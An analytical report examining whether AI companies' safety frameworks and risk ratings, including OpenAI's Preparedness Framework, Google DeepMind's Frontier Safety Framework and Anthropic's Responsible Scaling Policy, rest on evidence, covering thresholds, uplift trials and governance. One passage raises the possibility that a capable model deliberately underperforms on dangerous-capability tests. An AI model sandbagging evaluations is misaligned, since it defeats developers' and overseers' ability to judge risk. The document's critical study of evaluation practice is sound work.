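# Whether AI companies' risk ratings and safety frameworks rest on evidence or serve as marketing

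## The ratings, the frameworks and the charge against them

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which abilities of its models it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and deal mostly with the worst harms these models might help cause, such as a deliberately started epidemic or an attack on a country's computer networks. The company assigns a new model to a risk tier, a level of danger that calls for certain protections. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has tiers called High and Critical. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023.

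The ratings have official-sounding names, but no public authority assigns them. The company that built the model and intends to sell it also writes the scale, runs most of the tests and decides the rating. Critics conclude that the ratings are a form of advertising, while the companies present them as the findings of a young discipline. Which description is more accurate depends on what the companies do at each step from identifying a danger to releasing a model.

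### How one rating comes about

A company names a danger, writes a threshold for it, tests the model, assigns a tier, applies safeguards, decides on release and publishes a report. OpenAI's Astra model, which the company rated in August and September 2026, is a convenient example of the middle steps.

Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers, and that choice determines what its assessments can find. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories". An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models behind them, which describe how an ability would lead to harm. Google DeepMind chooses its categories using internal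 lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and AI research by AI, which Google groups with misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions).

For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, which is the ability that moves a model into a higher tier. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

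The evaluations come next, and they test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A test finds only what the tester manages to draw out of the model, so the results depend heavily on the effort put into doing this, which specialists call elicitation. Google writes that it tries to give its models suitable supporting software and computing time during testing, since others will build similar systems around the finished product. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

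Astra shows how test results lead to a risk tier. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. Moving a model up a tier for that reason is precautionary, because the company has not shown that the model has the ability, only that it cannot rule it out. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* claimed that the model meets the threshold and that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That claim needs quite different evidence from the August one, although both announcements use the word Critical.

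The tier broadly determines the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals them can use to run the model. Others use trained refusals, monitoring and access checks to limit what users can get from the model. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called residual risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

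Whether a company releases a model then depends on its risk tolerance, which is the most harm it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Google's framework contains no such figure. Google instead judges whether residual risk has fallen to "an acceptable level", partly by considering whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected.

Every company has much the same arrangement for who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 2026, describes a safety review at each stage, with oversight by a board committee. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most explicit. Staff specialists draft the company's periodic Risk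 Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether it is adequate and on what follows for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

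Companies publish the outcome in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that is released with the model. Anthropic also publishes redacted Risk Reports every three to six months. Outsiders consult on some tests and read some drafts. But Anthropic commits to a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for a review.

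### Three scales that do not line up

| Framework | Version | Tiers | What a tier brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | From 2023: AI Safety Levels. Since February 2026: thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Measures that Anthropic plans for itself, beside a more ambitious standard that it recommends to the whole industry |
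| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite in progress in August 2026 | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Tracked Capability Levels (significant harm), Critical Capability Levels (severe harm) | An assessment of residual risk; at the Critical levels, a safety case too |

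Anthropic's scale has changed the most. Anthropic (2023) originally put a chess program at ASL-1 and Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to matter. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy, and Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. From October 2024, the term covered only sets of safeguards, not models. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept the term for protections already in place, because it had come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". CB-1 and CB-2 are shorthand for the two weapons thresholds, which the policy itself describes in words.

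Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and is five versions behind the text of July 2026, although a news item of October 2026 announced it as new. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework. OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules in the same weeks that it was rating Astra.

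The same rating can also mean different things at different companies, so two models rated "critical" are not necessarily equally dangerous. OpenAI describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology, OpenAI's Critical tier covers a model that can help an expert make a novel and highly dangerous agent, or one that can do all the laboratory work with no human involved. Google's Critical level for biology concerns uplift to people with low to medium resources, which seems closer to OpenAI's High.

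A rating need not be about a particular model. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research "based on what we expect from future models", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about where the research is heading. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. However, an expectation is much harder for outsiders to test than a score.

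### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of a safety framework is older than any law on the subject. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, were developing it in 2023. Anthropic credited them when it published the first such framework on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, dates Google DeepMind's first version to 17 May 2024.

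That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve contain some provision for accountability and for updating the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven deal with elicitation.

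### What biosafety levels have that these lack

Anthropic says it modelled its levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish the scale in the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The level for a piece of work, from 1 to 4, depends on an assessment of how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and whether the procedure is likely to produce an aerosol. Much of the evidence comes from patients, outbreaks and past laboratory infections, and most of it predates the laboratory doing the work.

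The manual is guidance, and a laboratory's own institution, rather than an inspector, usually does the assessment and decides which level applies. The government tightly controls only some of the work. US law requires laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous agents and toxins to register and admit inspectors. So biology relies on self-assessment as well. But a university laboratory assesses itself against a scale it did not write, using facts that other people established, and it cannot redefine level 3 when its own experiments reach that level.

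Anthropic also pointed out in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels include existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels described systems that nobody had yet built. It compared the situation to "building the airplane while flying it". That is a fair excuse for vague upper tiers, but it also means that the name borrowed from biosafety suggests evidence that nobody had yet collected for AI.

### The charge

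The case against the ratings applies even if every company is honest. The company that will earn money from a model also decides which dangers count, sets the thresholds, builds the tests, interprets the results, judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient and chooses what to publish. Critics say no independent body evaluates the model before the company announces its tier and no government has approved the scale, so the company gains a reputation for responsibility without the two checks that would have justified it.

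Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and began to drop it once it no longer served the company's interest. She also argues that, since its first policy, Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm present systems do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, a model can stay within every threshold in a framework and still hurt people in ways the framework doesn't cover.

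Some of the companies' own documents support the critics. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. After the rewrite, it revised the threshold for automated research twice and the one for novel weapons once. The board approves such changes in consultation with the Trust, and nobody outside has to agree. Anthropic conceded in July that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the April revisions gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also published a reason for each change, and a company interested only in appearances would probably not keep such a candid changelog.

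The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that version 2 includes so little about its evaluations, and about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, that it "isn't much of a commitment". Readers have to go to the system cards to learn what the tests were.

There is also good evidence that safety practices benefit a company. In a passage that appears in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that such a reputation sometimes helps in a similar way with customers or the media. Khlaaf's complaint is about this same incentive, but Amodei regards it as a virtue because rivals then copy the practice.

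### The companies' answer

The companies reply that when they began there was no agreed science of AI risk and no regulator to apply one, and that a written policy is better than none. They are fairly open about these gaps. Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI presented its 2023 framework as a way to improve the understanding of catastrophic risk, thereby admitting that the understanding was poor. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary in its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, and writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of risk reports. It also supports much of the critics' remedy, saying that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments for safety are good enough.

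Companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Publishing commitments also exposes a company to embarrassment if it drops them. People could criticise Anthropic for giving up its pledge to pause development only because it had published the pledge in 2023.

The lack of a regulator explains why companies wrote their own rules in 2023, but that answer has weakened with time. It still explains something in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. It does not explain why the chief executive should have the last word in 2026, when competent outsiders such as METR exist. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section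 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw extensive non-public data and agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it published that view five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote of a related METR report on the speed of the company's research that "we redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

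### What it takes for a rating to rest on evidence

Judging ratings one at a time is more useful than arguing about rating systems as a whole, as both sides tend to do. A rating rests on evidence to the extent that its threshold is measurable, its tests are valid and repeatable, outsiders can check it, and it changes decisions.

A threshold is measurable if two informed people, given the same results, would agree on whether the model had crossed it. A threshold defined as a specific increase in the share of novices who complete a specific task would leave much less room for disagreement than one defined as "meaningful" help to a novice.

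Validity here means construct validity, or whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. For example, written questions about viruses can test a model's knowledge, but not whether that knowledge would get an amateur through months of laboratory work. Repeatability, a less demanding requirement, means that a second team running the same test with comparable elicitation should get roughly the same result.

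Outside checks on AI companies vary in depth. A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews a company's safety claims, sometimes with no more access than a paying customer has. An audit goes further, using non-public information to compare the company's claims and practices with a stated standard. The "external experts" mentioned in a press release may be evaluators, auditors, or a few consultants who commented on a draft.

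A rating changes decisions if the company would have acted differently on another result. If OpenAI had planned to release Astra on the same day, with the same protections, whatever the tests found, the Critical rating would have had no effect on the release. OpenAI says it has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, but a delay like that counts in favour of a rating only if the rating helped cause it.

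A rating can do well on one of the four and badly on another. A precautionary designation, for example, is weak as a measurement because the company has established only that it does not know the level of risk, but it may change what the company does more than any precise score would.

A risk tier may describe a model correctly even if it also helps Anthropic to hire or OpenAI to sell, just as a crash-test result stays true when the carmaker prints it in an advertisement. The company's motive matters when readers cannot verify a claim and have to decide how far to trust whoever is making it, because a seller's word about its own product deserves less credit than a disinterested tester's.

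## How the danger thresholds are set

A company learns little from careful testing if the threshold is vague or in the wrong place. Companies have considerable freedom in setting these thresholds. For example, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test for the danger of cyberattacks but have written quite different rules about it.

### What the cyber thresholds describe

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws. A Critical model can turn previously unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general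 goal. Neither definition depends on how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. To apply this threshold, Google has to estimate what the model can do, what attackers would do with it, and what they would have managed without it.

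Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, it described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, but wrote that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either, though it still runs cyber tests.

These differences had consequences in April 2026. Evaluators had built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no equivalent threshold, so its policy required no precautions for the model's hacking ability, though the company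 was free to take them.

A model can also reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's. Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks on its own, but the few criminal gangs able to profit from such break-ins already employ people who can do it. The model would have the ability OpenAI describes but would add little harm. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to Google's approach because it describes cyber risk in terms of lower barriers for malicious actors and greater potential impact.

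OpenAI's wording is useful because a company can test an ability directly, whereas it can only estimate harm. But the wording is not very precise. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high", and warns that models may greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate anything. OpenAI could answer that its definition says "including by automating", which leaves room for other kinds of help, but this makes it harder to know what else would count.

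OpenAI's announcement about Astra raises a similar difficulty. Under the written threshold, a model can reach Critical either by exploiting flaws or by devising new kinds of attack. The first route requires it to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems. OpenAI's 1 September summary of this route left out the severity levels and referred to "well-protected" systems. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience, but a model could fit the summary without meeting either part of the written threshold.

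The companies also leave out different information that readers need. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it gives no probability at which the risk of such harm becomes unacceptable. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, which accounts for probability, but Google gives no figure for "severe scale".

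### From a risk tolerance to a threshold

Engineers in older safety fields usually start with the level of risk that society will accept. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Designers then use decades of failure records to trace how an accident could happen and work out how reliable each part has to be.

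In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss how risk tiers might work for AI. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends basing the tiers on expected harm wherever the evidence allows. A regulator might decide, for instance, that a 1% chance of some serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. The paper argues that governments and the public should make this choice, although in practice the companies have made it. Society also bears the combined risk from all the companies, so ten firms could each stay within a tolerance that looks reasonable for one firm while their total risk exceeds what anyone would have agreed to.

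After setting a tolerance, a company should model how harm could occur, including who might attack, how often, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. It should then set the threshold at the capability where expected harm would exceed the tolerance. OpenAI writes threat models and sets its thresholds where a capability would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't state a tolerance, so outsiders can't check whether those thresholds are in the right place. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds in general as ad hoc and thinly justified.

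Their own method begins with a simple formula for each kind of attack:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the kinds of attack. This total is then multiplied by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if any paying customer can use the model and lower if only vetted customers can. It can exceed 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

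The figures in this example are invented:

| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | $5 million | $50 million |
| With AI | 20,000 | 0.2% | $5 million | $200 million |
| With AI, success rate ten times higher | 20,000 | 2% | $5 million | $2 billion |

In the second row, AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds, so it adds $150 million of harm a year. If restricting access cuts exposure to a fifth, the added harm falls to $30 million. If the company tolerates up to $100 million of added harm a year, it should not offer the model to everyone but could offer it to the restricted group.

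The third row changes only the success rate. The added harm is now $1.95 billion with open access and $390 million with restricted access, so the model is over the limit either way. The decision therefore depends on the success rate, which nobody has measured well. A company can count only how often its model succeeds on a practice network, not how often criminals would succeed against real firms whose staff are trying to stop them.

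Caputo and colleagues suggest handling such errors with safety buffers. They would set the threshold below the point where the central estimate reaches the tolerance, with a wider gap where measurement is poorer or the potential harm is greater. In the example, someone who trusted the success rate only to within a factor of ten would need a very wide gap. OpenAI did something similar in August when it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. But that kind of decision has no stated margin, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt triggers it.

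Expected harm is the same for a certain loss of $150 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $150 billion disaster, but many people would accept the first and refuse the second. The aviation and nuclear figures avoid this problem because they limit the probability of the disaster itself. An AI company could do the same by stating a separate limit on the probability of its worst scenarios.

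### What the calculation gives for real models

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and biological weapons, hoping to find minimum thresholds that all the companies could share. They got further in cybersecurity, where the records are better, and put a dollar figure on the harm. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this sum among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and assumed that AI would raise the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the kind. They calculated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if available to any paying customer, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

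They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, though they note that the law's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. On their assumptions, limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the harm to $0.32 billion. To get below $1 billion, a company's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. That target would be useful to an auditor, but the paper offers no evidence that any company meets it.

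The authors acknowledge that their inputs are mostly their own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten categories so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the effect of restricted access. Their two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network are 60%, which is Mythos Preview's score in the simulation, and 8.4%, which they get by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If that help offset three-quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

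The paper puts most weight on its finding that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, because this holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. However, the finding also depends on the assumed increase in attempts. If AI prompted only a hundredth of the assumed extra attempts, the total would be under $0.7 billion.

A greater difficulty with setting a threshold this way is that the total hardly depends on the ability in question. For a model that fails the simulated attack every time, the estimate is still about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. Raising the success rate from zero to six in ten adds only about a third. By this calculation, models therefore exceed the $1 billion threshold long before they can break into a network, and it can't show at what level of skill they crossed it. The choice of how much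 damage to tolerate matters at least as much. The $67.9 billion estimate is about 68 times California's figure but below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI calls severe. OpenAI doesn't say over what period it would count the damage.

Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that does not rely on the dollar estimate. A model would cross it by completing the whole simulated attack on a fixed computing budget. They fix the budget because models succeed more often when they can work for longer, so a model that fails every time on a small budget might succeed on a larger one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold, and no model from before 2026 would have.

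The proposed rule is easy to check, but its safeguard against luck doesn't work. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run won't trigger it. However, with the type of interval chosen (Clopper-Pearson), one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so a single success still triggers the rule.

The paper found too little evidence to propose a working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record for estimating the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Experts can guess, but there are too few real events to check their guesses against. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success stays small as long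 as any one stage remains very hard. AI models already help a great deal with planning. Obtaining, preparing and spreading an agent still involve physical obstacles and require practical laboratory skill, though AI may be weakening these barriers. No company has a standard test that covers all six stages.

The companies word the lower biological threshold fairly similarly, all describing help for people with limited skills or resources, but similar wording does not make the threshold easy to apply. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower weapons threshold. It added that "many models already" give significant help on a literal reading of the upper threshold, but that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic was candid about this, and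 the literal reading may well have been unreasonable. Even so, a threshold restrains a company less if the company can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

Setting a numerical threshold would not have solved this by itself. In Anthropic's trials, experts who had help from Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may mean nothing.

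Automated AI research needs a different approach, because faster research does no harm directly but could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues propose that a company would cross the threshold when AI made its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They base this rule on the companies' own wording. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, while Anthropic's is a doubling, which the company explains as two years' progress in one. Three months at five times the normal speed produces fifteen months' progress, a gain of one year, which is the same gain as a year at double speed. Google refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which fits either.

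The rule was applied to Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, in April 2026, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, based on just two Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's models were therefore improving about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

A 2.7-fold speed-up is more than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. That threshold has further conditions, including a plausible case that automation caused much of the speed-up, so the figure does not prove that Anthropic had crossed it. It does show that progress could be fast enough to raise concern under Anthropic's wording without triggering the shared rule. The paper proposes that rule as a minimum, and companies could set stricter limits. The rule also measures only past progress, made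 before the new model was available to help with research. A jump in scores might come from extra computing power rather than from automation, although the paper argues that such rapid progress would justify precautions whatever its cause.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has published a much more sweeping criticism of the thresholds. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* gives the views of Collman, Rogero and Brewer rather than the institute's. It argues that a company that lists and tests for the dangers it can foresee is implicitly claiming that everything else is safe enough to ignore, and assuming that its tests would catch a dangerous ability. Neither assumption is secure, because a test shows only the least a model can do,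 and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly.

Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small. Google now includes large-scale manipulation in its framework, so a company can evidently track such a danger before it is well understood.

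They want each company to publish estimates of the total risk and of the chance that its tests miss something, along with the risk it would still accept after applying safeguards. Even a rough estimate, such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated", would be an improvement, they suggest, because risks of 20%, 2% and 0.2% call for very different decisions. They add that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

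Some of their criticism is weaker. They object, for example, that companies write of models that "pose" risks rather than models that they "assess to" pose risks, but this is more a matter of ordinary drafting than of hidden overconfidence. The frameworks they reviewed also date from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since replaced several. But their main complaint still applies. Neither OpenAI, which promises only to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, nor Google gives a figure. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades the frameworks, has found that no company scores well on risk tolerance.

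Caputo and colleagues only partly accept the usual argument for describing thresholds in words, which is that made-up numbers would be worse because readers would mistake guesses for measurements. They write that numerical estimates for some risks come with "unacceptably large error bars", and that companies should use carefully described scenarios instead. But they recommend thresholds based on capability alone only where scenarios won't work either. They also name cybersecurity as a field where numerical estimates look feasible, yet OpenAI relies on descriptions of capability there.

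The reply is strongest in the biological case. If a company announced a 0.3% yearly chance that its model would lead to an epidemic, nobody could check the figure, and the company would have a strong incentive to choose a low one. The reply is less convincing in cybersecurity. The $67.9 billion estimate is unreliable, but Anterola and colleagues published their assumptions, so other people can see which ones matter and argue about them. Nobody can do that with a phrase like "severe scale". A wide range published with its assumptions also doesn't imply precision, so the warning about false precision applies mainly to single figures.

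The reply does not answer the demand for a stated risk tolerance, because a company can decide on a tolerance without measuring the risk. It can say that it will accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, even if it does not know how likely its model is to cause them. Outsiders could then ask whether the evidence shows that the model stays within the limit. For biological weapons, the answer at present would often be that nobody can tell, and the company would have to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

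## How a model is tested and placed in a tier

A company can't directly test whether its model would help an amateur start an epidemic, because the only conclusive experiment would be a real attempt to start one. Instead, it chooses a proxy task, a harmless exercise that stands in for some part of the feared act. It then tries to get the model's best performance on the task, scores it, compares the score with a cut-off and places the model in a tier. Any of these steps can go wrong, and careful work at one can't make up for a mistake at another.

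### One biology test from start to finish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a trial of whether the model could help someone with little training obtain a biological weapon. As a proxy, Anthropic had participants spend up to two days writing a plan for doing so. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a list of the steps that a real attempt would involve. Plans from the internet group scored 25% on average, and plans from the Opus 4 group scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. From its threat modelling, Anthropic estimated that making an attacker five times as likely to succeed would add significant risk, while an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable.

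The trial could have tested for the wrong danger. Lone amateurs are only one kind of attacker, and a trial designed around them would reveal little about the danger of a model that mainly helped trained biologists.

The test may also have failed to elicit the model's full ability, which usually makes a model look weaker than it is. Two days is not long, and some participants may have used Claude badly, in which case their marks reflect their own skill more than the model's. Removing the safeguards helped, because refusals hide what a model can do. A test can also make a model look stronger than it is, if the training data included similar questions or if graders reward confident prose.

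The score was imprecise. Each group had only about ten people, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way on both averages. If those margins describe the uncertainty about the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, and the cut-off of 2.8 is well inside that range. The ratio is also very sensitive to the comparison group's score. If the internet users had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Claude group would have produced a ratio above 3.

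### What a good plan proves

The weakest step is using scores for attack plans as a proxy for an attacker's chance of success, which is what Anthropic's limits concerned. It is doubtful that the scores measure that chance. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps, each worth 10% of the score. A model that raises a plan from three correct steps to six doubles its score, but the attack still fails. A later model that raises plans from 90% to 100% adds little to the score, but it might turn failure into success. The scores could therefore exaggerate the danger of one model and understate the danger of the next.

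A plan also leaves out most of the physical work, such as keeping cells alive, noticing contaminated cultures and working out why a step failed.

Anthropic ran other tests on Opus 4, including virology questions with images, long exercises in designing laboratory procedures and attempts to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. All of these took place at a computer, so agreement among them would be less reassuring than usual. A model could do well on every one without being much use to an amateur at a laboratory bench. To rule this out, a company would need to show that people whose plans earn higher marks also do better at harmless laboratory work of the same kind.

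### Why "cannot rule out" is a different claim

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. It wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model. This is consistent with the planning trial, where the uplift of about 2.5 was below the 2.8 limit but Anthropic judged it too close to rely on.

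OpenAI did much the same on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run software for its user. The tests covered the stages of creating a biological threat, how to troubleshoot virology experiments and laboratory protocols, and practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, a rating it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It called the decision precautionary and conceded that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

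A company can show that a model has crossed a threshold only if the whole plausible range of results lies above it, and can rule the ability out only if the whole range lies below. Opus 4's range was 1.4 to 4.4 and the limit was 2.8, so Anthropic could do neither and moved the model up a tier as a precaution.

This means that a model can enter a higher tier either because it has become more dangerous or because the test results are too inconclusive. If the margins are read as above, Anthropic would have needed nearly thirty times as many participants, with the same averages, to bring the whole range below 2.8. Running a trial that large to avoid a precaution would have been expensive. The two designations therefore don't establish that Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could help an amateur make a weapon.

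Moving a model up a tier is still sensible when unnecessary safeguards cost money and inconvenience some biologists, while a missed danger could kill many people. But it removes much of the pressure to find out whether the model needs the safeguards, because proof that it does changes little once they are in place. Eleven months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether a model passes CB-1, its lower weapons threshold.

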